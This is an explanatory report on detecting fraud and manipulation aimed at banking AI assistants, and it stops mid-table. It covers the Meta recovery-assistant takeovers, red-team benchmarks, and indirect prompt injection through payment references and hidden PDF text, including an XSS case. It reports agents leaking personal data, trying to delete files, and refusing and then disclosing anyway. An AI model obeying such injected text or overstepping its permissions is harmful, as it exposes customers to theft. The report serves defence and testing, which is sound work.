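# Detecting fraud, manipulation and misuse aimed at AI systems in financial firms

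## Which AI systems can attackers reach in a financial firm, and what counts as a signal?

Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, check identities, score loan applications, assess insurance claims and, in some cases, start payments. These systems all take in material from people outside the firm, such as a typed question, a selfie, a payslip or a photograph of a dented car. Someone who wants money or data can craft that material to make the system reach the wrong result. Fraud teams and security teams can miss such attempts, because fraud teams watch accounts and payments, security teams watch for intruders, and an attack on a model may involve neither a strange payment nor an intruder.

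A customer-facing model is an AI system that takes input from customers or the public, or whose output reaches them. A model-driven process is a business process, such as onboarding, lending or claims, in which a model's output decides or strongly shapes the outcome. An attacker can influence a model without conversing with it, for example by filling in a form that the model scores.

### The exposed systems

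The broadest recent overview of where firms use AI is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. This consultation report, dated June 2026, draws on surveys and talks with industry and describes adoption sector by sector, mostly in words. Turner's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a final version followed on 15 October with more on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

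The most visible target is the assistant in a banking app. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. According to the Financial Stability Board, such assistants can handle routine queries, payments and loan requests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 74% of surveyed firms had AI customer support at pilot stage or beyond. The share was 82% among financial technology start-ups and 67% among established firms. These figures count a small trial the same as a service that every customer uses.

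A voice bot works much like a text chatbot, but uses speech software to turn the caller's words into text for the model and read the answer aloud. Some firms also treat the caller's voice as proof of identity, so attackers may try to fake it.

Financial firms use AI to check the identity of people who open accounts remotely. The applicant photographs a passport and films their own face, and models check whether the document is genuine, whether the faces match and whether a live person is in front of the camera. The Financial Stability Board found this use of AI especially well established among payment firms, which use it for onboarding and for the legally required "know your customer" checks that establish who a customer is. One digital bank in its case studies compares the backgrounds of the pictures as well as the faces, which helps it find the people who control mule accounts, which criminals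 use to pass on stolen money.

Credit and fraud scores mostly rely on older kinds of machine learning, such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Several banks let such models approve or decline requests for cards, car loans and higher credit limits, though the Financial Stability Board describes banks as more cautious about using AI in core customer decisions than in operations and risk management. Some of the models also use "alternative data" such as cash flow and payment behaviour. This can help people with little credit history get credit, but applicants may be able to manipulate the data, for instance by moving the same money in and out of an account. To detect fraud, banks and payment firms of all sizes score payments as they happen, so every payment a thief attempts is an input to the model.

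Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing fixed rules with learned models for claims, underwriting and fraud identification, at a pace that varies by country. The material exposed to attackers is whatever the claimant sends in.

Another possible target is an AI agent that can move money. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, describes an AI agent as a system that plans, decides and acts for a user, with access to several systems and databases. It is hard to establish how many financial agents can make payments. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, Bryan Zhang, who directs the research centre behind the survey, describes agentic systems as mainstream. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still lists agentic payments as an emerging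 use. These accounts can both be right, because many agents do internal work that doesn't involve making payments. For example, one large bank's agent proposes new fraud-detection rules, and human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect.

Attackers can also reach AI systems used only inside the firm, because outsiders write much of what passes through a back office. Four of the five most common uses in the Cambridge survey are back-office functions. The Financial Stability Board describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a quick underwriting opinion. Software now analyses the client information in each email and drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds for the underwriting team to review. A regional bank uses a language model to extract figures from small businesses' loan documents. Customers don't use either system directly, but their words and files can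 end up in both.

### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose a customer types: "Why did this shop charge me twice, and can I get the second payment back?" Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, split the path of such a request into eight stages. Condensed and applied to a bank, it runs like this:

1. The message arrives. Whoever controls the session wrote it, which may mean the customer or a thief holding the customer's phone.
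2. The bank's software builds a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It opens with the system prompt, the firm's standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits. The software adds a list of available tools. If an outside supplier runs one of them, that supplier's description of the tool goes in too.
3. The software retrieves records: recent transactions, help pages, earlier conversations, perhaps an uploaded receipt. Outsiders wrote parts of these. A payer chose the payment reference, a merchant chose its trading name, and anyone at all could have produced the receipt.
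4. The model processes the whole text and produces either an answer or a tool call, a request to other software to fetch data or take an action. No new outside text enters at this point, but all the earlier text takes effect here.
5. The software runs the tool, say a search of the dispute system, and adds the result to the prompt. A merchant's emailed explanation might be part of that result. Steps 3 to 5 can repeat several times.
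6. The reply goes to the customer. If the assistant keeps a memory, text from this exchange can reappear in step 3 of a later one.

The firm fully controls only the system prompt and its own help pages. Most of the rest is untrusted content, meaning any text, file or data in a model's input that someone outside the firm could have written. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to instruct it. The injection is direct when the user types the text in step 1, and indirect when the text arrives inside other content in steps 2, 3 or 5. In indirect injection, the user is often the victim, and the attacker may never have opened the app.

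### Why a language model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Websites build commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and insert text that a visitor typed, such as a surname. Carelessly written programs joined the command and the surname into one string, so attackers typed commands into the surname box. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the two separately, so the database never executes the surname, whatever it contains.

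David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, and it has no separate channel for commands. The bank's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's payment reference form one sequence, and any part of it can change the prediction. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

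Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) help to explain why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. They then tested it on text whose style and label disagreed. Style outweighed the label in one model, where text written the way users write scored 99.7% as user text under a user label and still 87.6% under a tool-output label.

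Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. The paper's most detailed analysis is of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model far behind today's best, so the percentages do not transfer to a bank's current assistant, though the mechanism might.

A mathematical argument goes further. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any method could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. With both sources equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

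P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the best possible method still errs 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero, and trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary, so at the level of single words they overlap. The remaining steps show that untrusted text feeds into the computation that selects tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify good behaviour across an unlimited number of ways to encode the same request.

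Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that the overlap exists in the model's representation of words in context, which is what matters in practice. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how large the error is, so a model that fails very rarely is still possible. The theorem also does not cover designs in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run. For example, a bank can write a fixed rule that blocks any transfer to a new payee until the customer confirms it on a separate screen, and no wording in a prompt changes that rule.

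*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem. Even perfect separation would not resolve every case, because a more nuanced policy, as the paper points out, must find the instructions inside data and then decide whether to follow them. Such cases are common in banking. For example, an invoice that reads "pay by Friday" is data containing an instruction, and a customer who uploads it may want the invoice paid by Friday.

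### Manipulation, misuse and ordinary fraud

Manipulation means giving a model input designed to make it act against its operator's or user's interests. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a page of product reviews in which someone has hidden a claim that the user authorised a tip and an instruction to use the payment tool. Manipulation of a scoring model usually takes the form of evasion, which means making small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it. Attackers often probe the model first by sending many inputs to learn where its decision changes.

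Misuse means using a working model for a purpose its operator forbids, without necessarily tricking it. For example, a money launderer might open a genuine account and ask the bank's assistant, over several weeks, which kinds of transfer the bank tends to delay. Each question may be harmless on its own, and each answer may be accurate. Misuse can turn into manipulation once the assistant starts refusing and the user looks for ways around the refusals.

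In ordinary fraud, the criminal deceives a person. For example, a caller poses as the bank's security team and persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer asks an AI assistant to make the transfer, and the assistant correctly does so. The bank has good reason to stop the payment, but inspecting the model's input for tricks will not help because the customer's request contains none.

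Loan applications are a borderline case because they can involve either ordinary fraud or an attack on the model. If an applicant overstates their income, the lie would also have worked on a clerk, and the lender's usual income checks apply. But an applicant who submits twenty versions of the form to find the income at which the decision changes is probing the model, and checking the income on any one form will not reveal this.

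### Signals, and why security logs can miss an attack

A signal is a trace that is more likely under attack or misuse than in normal use. For example, invisible characters between the letters of a message are a signal because few customers type them. An alert is a signal, or a combination of signals, strong enough to start a response. A single refused request might count only as a signal, while several refusals followed by a request for another customer's address could justify an alert. The threshold a firm should set for alerts depends on how many harmless sessions leave the same traces.

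Standard security monitoring looks for intrusions. FINRA stresses that prompt injection does not require one, because the attacker exploits a system that already has legitimate access to the firm's data. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

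In the earlier example of the customer with the double charge, text in a transaction record could steer the assistant into fetching the customer's address and card list. The access log would show the assistant's own account, with valid credentials and on its usual server, calling a function it has permission to call for a customer who really was logged in. These entries would be accurate and look ordinary. The request for an address looks odd only when compared with the customer's question, which was about a shop, and access logs don't normally contain that question.

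Attacks that exceed the AI system's permissions are easier to detect, because access controls that refuse such attempts can also record them. Turner describes a Financial Stability Board case study in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could expose one early. An attacker who stays within the system's permissions and succeeds on the first try produces no failed calls.

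Scoring models and identity checks record a successful attack the same way they record a legitimate case. When a fraud model wrongly passes a stolen-card payment, it logs a low risk score and an approval, as it does for thousands of honest payments that day. A forged face that passes an identity check produces the same entry as a real one. The signal is often a pattern across many cases, such as a run of near-identical applications or the same room appearing behind different faces.

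## How do people talk a customer-service AI into harmful actions or disclosures?

In spring 2026 attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for help with them. Banks restore access to locked accounts in much the same way, and filings with US state authorities by Meta, which owns Instagram, document the case unusually well.

### The Instagram takeovers

According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March that it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. Hackers later posted a video of the attack on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the steps it showed:

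1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the victim's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset for the victim's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

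The system never checked whether the email address in step 3 matched the one already on the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug in separate code and states that the support tool itself worked as intended. Most press reports describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Both accounts can be true, since the attackers lied about who owned the new address and the software that should have caught the lie did not. A fixed rule comparing the two addresses would have stopped them. A filter for suspicious phrases would have found little to block, because the attackers needed no clever wording.

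Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, protected the accounts that used it. The attackers could still trigger a password reset, but they could not log in with the new password alone. The hackers behind the video also said the method failed on these accounts.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, by Meta's count. They date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later, which averages about 460 accounts a day. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. The overall total is probably an upper bound too.

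The dates are also uncertain. Telegram messages seen by 404 Media suggest that the flaw had existed for several months (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Meta disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks, but there were reports of further hijackings in the following days (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*).

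### Why account recovery at a bank has the same weakness

When a customer forgets a password, the firm usually verifies their identity by sending a reset code to the phone number or email address it has on record. Anyone who can change that record can receive the code. At many banks, the same phone number also receives the codes that approve payments, so a thief who changes it may be able to send money as well as log in.

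Suppose a caller tells a bank's assistant that they have lost their phone and want to register a new number. The assistant asks for a date of birth and a postcode, which a thief may have bought or stolen. If the answers match, the assistant changes the number, and a few minutes later the caller asks for a password reset. Each request looks routine. The bank can prevent this by sending the reset code only to a contact that was on file before the conversation began. Customers who have lost access to every registered contact then need a slower route, such as a branch visit.

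An AI agent that chooses its own identity check may pick one that proves nothing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which two agents correctly refused a manipulative email, but it calls their verification circular because they tried to verify a chat account by messaging that same account, which an attacker might already have controlled. Sending a code to an address the requester has just supplied is circular in the same way.

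The clearest trace of this attack is a contact change followed by a credential reset, especially if the new contact has never appeared on the account before. A login from an unfamiliar device and a payment to a new payee make the pattern much more suspicious. Honest customers who replace a phone may also change their contact details and reset their credentials, so the bank might respond with step-up authentication, which requires extra proof of identity for actions that look risky. The bank can also check whether the same new email address or phone number appears on several accounts. Location is weaker evidence because the Instagram attackers faked it.

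### Getting an assistant to reveal information

An assistant that can't change anything can still reveal information it shouldn't. Milton Leal, a researcher at the outsourcing firm TELUS Digital, set up 24 models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as banking customer-service assistants and attacked them with automated prompts. Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, reports that every model failed at least some of the tests, with attack success rates ranging from 1% to over 64%.

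One assistant told a user who claimed to be a researcher how creditworthiness was scored, including the weights for payment history, credit utilisation and account mix. Another produced internal eligibility documentation after a simple request about formatting. A third wrote several paragraphs of invented customer testimonials, which a fraudster could use in a phishing campaign.

Some assistants refused and then supplied the information anyway. A bank that counts refusals as successful defences could wrongly record these conversations as safe. A better sign is a refusal followed by a long answer, or by text that resembles an internal document. Leal also observes that criminals treat refusals as clues and keep rewording their requests until one works. A sign of this is a series of refused messages that ask for the same thing in different words. Honest customers also rephrase, particularly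 when an assistant has misunderstood them, so the content of the request matters as much as the number of attempts.

These results do not show how often real banks' chatbots leak secrets, because Leal tested models in an assigned role, without the other controls that surround a deployed assistant. The article also doesn't establish that the scoring weights were genuine. A model that has never received a bank's scoring rules can still invent plausible ones, which might mislead a customer but would be of little use to a fraudster. TELUS Digital also sells automated testing of this kind, so it benefits when banks worry about their chatbots.

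The second edition of the benchmark ran more than 620,000 simulated attacks on 34 models, again with every model acting as a bank's assistant. TELUS Digital (2026) reports success rates from 1.3% to 93%, with ten models below 5%. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against models that reason before answering, compared with 55.1% for the others. TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks* reports an 86% failure rate for models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. A bank that picks a small model to save money may therefore be taking on considerable risk.

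The headline rates are a poor measure of banking risk, though, because the attacks also covered subjects such as terrorism and self-harm. Even the best models had weaknesses in some categories, including privacy and fraud. The benchmark also counted every reply that refused and then engaged with the topic as a complete failure, even if it offered only related information. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) introduces CNFinBench, a Chinese financial benchmark with a finer scale. A strict refusal with no leakage scores 5, a clear refusal with a mild leak scores 4, and indirect help such as redacted data scores 2. That seems more useful to a bank, which would treat a reply that names a department very differently from one that reveals a customer's address.

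### Pushing an assistant to act

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated financial systems, because text alone cannot show whether an attack would have moved money or approved a claim. Its 31 scenarios cover lending, insurance, securities, payments, risk management and anti-money-laundering work. Each has a database the agent can change, permission checks, compliance rules and an audit log. The team used real regulatory cases to build 107 weaknesses into the scenarios, such as ways to obtain a fraudulent approval or keep a violation out of the log.

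An attack counts as successful if the agent's actions trigger one of these weaknesses. The test determines this from the tool calls, the resulting database changes and the conversation. Experts wrote the initial attacks, language models generated variants, and experts checked the results. The test applies eight techniques to each of the 107 weaknesses, for 856 attacks in all.

The table below shows how often those attacks succeeded with each technique, averaged over the ten models in the study. The last column lists traces a bank could look for.

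| Technique | What the attacker does | Average success | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role playing | Assigns the assistant a character with different rules | 33% | A request to take on another identity |
| Instruction overriding | Claims that the assistant's rules no longer apply | 31% | References to the assistant's own instructions |
| Hypothetical scenarios | Presents the request as a test or a thought experiment | 31% | An imaginary case that contains real account details |
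| Emotional manipulation | Claims distress or an emergency | 28% | Urgency paired with a request to skip a check |
| Authority impersonation | Poses as a manager or an official | 25% | Claims of staff authority in a customer channel |
| Direct JSON injection | Imitates the structured data that programs exchange | 23% | Field names and brackets in a customer's message |
| Progressive prompting | Moves from harmless requests to forbidden ones | 23% | Requests that become steadily more sensitive |
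| Encoding obfuscation | Disguises the request in a code such as Base64 | 21% | Long strings of unreadable characters |

Techniques that use ordinary language tend to be more successful and are the hardest to recognise. Few customers write in Base64, but many contact their bank in real distress, perhaps because someone has stolen their wallet abroad. A bank that treated distress alone as a sign of manipulation would mistreat them. Urgency is a stronger sign when the person also wants the assistant to skip an identity check.

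Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks adapted to finance, meaning impersonated authority and emotional pressure, work better than technical ones. Their figures only partly support this, because role playing and instruction overriding had higher average success rates than either. The paper also reports two different success rates for gradual persuasion against Qwen3-Max, 64.5% in the discussion and 38.3% in the results table.

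The choice of model made a large difference:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses opened by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
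| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column says more about a persistent attacker, who can try one technique after another. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight would work is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

At Claude-Haiku-4.5's attack success rate of 6.7%, attacks would have exploited about 43% of the 107 weaknesses if successes were independent. They exploited only 28 (26%), because the roughly 57 successful attacks were concentrated on the same weaknesses. A bank that finds such weak procedures and puts them under fixed rules could therefore stop several kinds of attack at once.

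Attack success rates also varied by type of business. Lending had the lowest or second-lowest rate for every model, while insurance had the highest for three of the ten models, including the two that performed worst overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because credit decisions follow explicit numerical thresholds, whereas insurance work leaves more room for exceptions and urgent pleas.

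The team also tested three guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of harmless requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 22% of attacks and flagged 12% of harmless requests. LLaMA Guard 3 did worse than chance, catching 37% of attacks and flagging 44% of harmless requests. All three are general-purpose filters, and a request to approve an ineligible claim may contain nothing they would flag as dangerous.

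The models FinVault tested are now well behind the best available, so its percentages are a poor guide to the risk at a bank that uses a current one. However, its attacks came from a prepared set, and a criminal who studied one bank's assistant and adapted to its replies might succeed more often. The success rates also count a small disclosure the same as a large fraudulent payment.

### Attacks that only the whole conversation reveals

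*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a simulated bank to test whether AI agents can tell when a request that is safe in one conversation is dangerous in another. The agent has 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools for jobs such as changing contact details, resetting PINs and moving money. A second model plays a fraudulent caller, who knows only what the scenario allows and changes approach when an attempt fails.

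In one type of scenario, a caller gives a recovery code that is almost right, then gives the correct one immediately after the first fails. The second code would pass if checked alone, but the near miss just before it suggests the caller is guessing. In another, a caller admits that some money is other people's payroll and later asks to move it between two accounts in the same name. That transfer would normally be routine, but the earlier admission makes it suspicious.

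The four agents tested handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the 107 scenarios safely. Results varied widely by type of fraud. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best overall, was safe in eight of the nine account-takeover scenarios, while Nemotron-3 Ultra was safe in three. No agent was safe in more than two of the nine money-mule scenarios. A mule may be a genuine customer with the right password, so passing an identity check does not make a request legitimate.

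These runs gave the agents the policy documents relevant to each case. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%, so some of the risk comes from assistants failing to find the rule they are supposed to apply.

Pai and Xian present the results as preliminary. They ran each scenario once and used the same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, as both caller and judge. The judge read transcripts with no separate check of the tool calls, so it may have passed some conversations in which the agent did something unsafe. The tests included no honest callers, so the scores don't measure how many ordinary customers a cautious agent would turn away.

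*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses simulated attackers who work more gradually. They build trust, introduce the subject, increase the pressure and then leave, with casual conversation in between. Some start with a small amount of money. After a refusal, an attacker may switch from urgency to emotional pressure. In a log, the request stays the same while the reason for it changes. For example, a caller might first say a payment is due today, then that a manager has approved it, and finally that a sick relative needs the money.

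A filter that checks one message at a time will miss such a sequence, and so will a system that keeps no record after the chat closes. An attacker who fails can open a new chat, so a bank needs to carry failed identity checks and refused requests over to the next session on the same account. Sharing these records between channels also helps, because someone refused by the chatbot could otherwise start again with the voice bot.

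### Misuse without trickery

Some people may simply want free use of the model rather than anything from a customer's account. In March 2026, developers used the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a free programming assistant. According to Lockhart's *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI*, they worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers and connected their own code editors to the same service. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Chipotle tightened its controls, and that people also used Amazon's shopping assistant for unrelated work. McLaughlin and Holmes's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that technology suppliers have also had trouble keeping corporate chatbots on topic.

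Lawyers interviewed by Gizmodo thought it highly unlikely that the Chipotle project broke the main US computer-crime law, because the bot was free and open to the public. Chipotle might still have a claim under its terms of use. Because such misuse may not be a crime, a bank should write acceptable-use terms for its assistant and enforce them with technical limits.

The same behaviour can be hostile. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance on prompt risks, lists "denial of wallet", in which an attacker uses so many tokens that the service becomes unaffordable or unavailable. Firms often pay for a model by the token, so long messages and requests for long answers raise the bill. An assistant that searches records or calls other tools for each question can cost even more.

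Both kinds of overuse show up in the volume and timing of messages. A program can send messages at all hours and faster than anyone can type. It may also contact the chat service without loading the page or app screen that a customer would use. At a bank, requests for code are an obvious sign of unrelated work, although a business customer might reasonably ask for help connecting its accounting software. Spending limits for each customer and session can contain the cost even when the bank cannot tell what the person intends.

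Reconnaissance is harder to distinguish from normal service, because honest customers also ask what income qualifies for a loan, which documents the bank accepts, or when it holds a transfer for review. Probing through the chat is a clearer sign, for example when someone raises their stated income by £500 with each question until the answer changes. Another sign is a group of new accounts used to ask the same questions in the same order and then submit applications just inside the limits.

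A bank can limit what an assistant can give away. *AI Insights* advises against defences that depend on secrecy and warns that attackers may extract the system prompt. A fraud threshold therefore doesn't belong in that prompt. If a separate program applies the threshold, the assistant needs only the result. But a fraudster can learn something even from the result. A customer whose payment the bank has stopped will reasonably want to know why, and an assistant that explains the exact reason also tells a money launderer what to change next time.

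## How can a payment reference or an uploaded document take control of a bank's assistant?

An attacker can manipulate a bank's assistant without ever opening a chat with it, by planting instructions in a payment reference or an invoice. In banking, this indirect prompt injection works as follows:

1. An outsider writes an instruction into a field that the bank accepts from anyone.
2. The bank stores the field with the customer's other records, where it may sit for weeks.
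3. The customer asks the assistant a routine question, such as what they spent this month.
4. The bank's software retrieves the matching records, including the outsider's, and adds them to the prompt.
5. The model obeys the instruction. It may change what it tells the customer or request a tool call that the customer never asked for.
6. The customer reads the altered reply, or the bank's software runs the tool with the customer's permissions.

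The attacker needs very little access, because anyone who knows a customer's account number can send a payment, and anyone can email a business an invoice. Web pages can redirect customers' own AI agents in a similar way. In 2026, two security companies showed that the method worked against assistants at real banks.

### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker only sent a customer €0.02, with instructions for the model in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant to show recent transactions, it replied with a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank. In a real attack, a customer who complied could have given a criminal their login details.

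Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real transactions. Customers may also trust the assistant more than other chatbots, as a survey by the bank Bunq claims in its title (*Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, 2026). In *Prompt Injection*, published by the German banks' association, Dang advises people to distrust login prompts in AI answers and to go directly to the official website. Going to the official website helps less when the prompt appears in the official app. A bank could make it easier for customers to distrust login prompts by never letting its assistant ask for login details, and by telling customers so.

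Bunq's assistant had guardrails, but they missed the attack. Vissers and Van hamme show a guardrail catching a crude injection with high confidence, but a carefully written injection looked much like normal transaction data and contained no stock phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. A check of the description alone found little wrong, because the text became dangerous only after the software had placed it in the prompt and the model had acted on it.

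Blue41, the company where Vissers and Van hamme did this work, proposes four layers of control:

1. Give the assistant only the fields it needs. A question about total spending, for example, requires amounts and dates but no descriptions.
2. Treat everything the software retrieves as data, and keep it separate from instructions.
3. Restrict what the assistant can write and do, so that it cannot freely produce links, ask for passwords or start sensitive processes.
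4. Monitor what the assistant retrieves, writes and does, and compare that with its normal behaviour.

Ordinary software can enforce the first and third layers with fixed rules. The second is harder because language models can't reliably tell data from instructions. Blue41 sells the fourth, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that guardrails are not enough. Its article gives no figures for how often monitoring would catch such an attack or how often the attack worked. Blue41 also doesn't describe the changes Bunq made, reporting only that the two companies checked together that the changes had fixed the problem. A later version of the article leaves out Bunq's name.

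### A reply that ran as code

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) describes a more serious flaw at an unnamed business bank. XSS stands for cross-site scripting, a long-known weakness of websites. If a site displays a stranger's text without neutralising the characters that mark code, the visitor's browser may run code hidden in that text. The code then has the same access to the site as the logged-in visitor.

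The testers, who were customers of the bank, asked its assistant to add a payee whose name contained web-page code. The assistant repeated the name in its reply, and the browser ran the code, which was a harmless test script. The testers did this within two minutes of first using the assistant. A filter blocked a well-known form of the attack, but a rarer form got through.

The testers then built a version that fetched a larger program from an outside server, used the customer's session to query the bank's systems, and sent the answer out. In their demonstration, it collected only the customer's email address. The bank had no content security policy, which is a list of the sources a browser may load a page's code from. Nothing else restricted what the program could do in the session. According to Positive Security, multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the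 account.

The attack still required the customer to type the code into the chat, but the testers found two ways for an outsider to deliver it instead.

The first was a PDF invoice in which they hid the code and some instructions as white text on a white background. When a customer uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran. The hidden instructions gave the assistant a plausible reason to repeat the payee's odd name in full. This worked better than a direct order, which was more likely to trigger the bank's safeguards.

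The second route was a payment reference. The European transfer system SEPA limits references to 140 characters and forbids the symbols that web code needs, so an ordinary banking page would be very hard to attack this way. But a language model can turn permitted characters back into forbidden ones if the text tells it how. The testers split their text between two transfers of one cent each, and the assistant combined them. In the recorded demonstration, they also repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question because they were wary of sending too many strange payments through a live system. This makes the evidence for this route weaker than for the invoice.

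Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July and followed up two days later. The bank then acknowledged the report within minutes and announced a fix about two and a half hours after that. It had at first classified the problem as one that affected only the user who typed the code. That was wrong because other people could also put text in front of the assistant. Staff who assess such reports need to ask who could have written any part of the prompt, including the records that the software retrieves.

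A quick retest suggested that the bank now encodes every reply, which makes the browser display code as text instead of running it. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* recommends the same remedy for a similar weakness. Encoding does not stop the model from following instructions hidden in the text, so a hidden instruction could still lead the assistant to add the wrong payee.

The testers did not explore two other possible routes. The bank's system forwarded one of their conversations to a human agent, whose screen might also have run the code. The bank also advertises AI agents that analyse transactions, and an injected payment reference might influence those too. Positive Security sells security testing, but the bank's quick fix supports its account of the basic flaw.

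### Experiments on a simulated banking agent

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) measured how often indirect injection succeeds, which neither case shows. Their paper, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tests a fictitious bank using AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools and the data it reads contains attack text. The banking part has 11 tools and 16 customer tasks. The researchers injected instructions for the agent to email the customer's personal data to the attacker before continuing with the task.

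The six models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B), all now several generations old. Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most of them and 40% against Llama 4. Most models also completed fewer of the customer's own tasks under attack, with drops of 15 to 50 percentage points.

The attack's success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Asking for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4, but asking for other personal data succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attacker asked for a password together with two other details, four of the six models leaked at least some passwords. Safety training seems to have taught the models to be careful with the word "password" but not to check who was asking. A criminal can do harm without the password, because a caller who knows a customer's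 address and balance can pose convincingly as the bank.

Attacks also worked somewhat better when the injected text correctly named the customer and the model. Against GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%. Someone who sends a bank transfer usually knows the recipient's name and could include it in the payment reference.

The team then tested defences on GPT-4o. A classifier that scans tool results for injections and a program that repeats the customer's request after every tool call each cut attack success to zero. A tool filter, which makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it starts, cut it to 3.1%. But when the team added 32 tasks covering other banking services to the original 16, no defence stopped every attack. Repeating the request became much less effective. The classifier still stopped nearly all the attacks, but it now blocked a lot of legitimate work.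 A bank that had tested only the original tasks would have been too confident in both defences.

### Newer models on the same test suite

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, including its banking tasks. They put the same attack text either in the data a tool returned, where a payment reference would appear, or in the tool's description, which an outside supplier might write. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in the banking tasks for six of the models.

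| Model | Text in returned data | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 35.6% |
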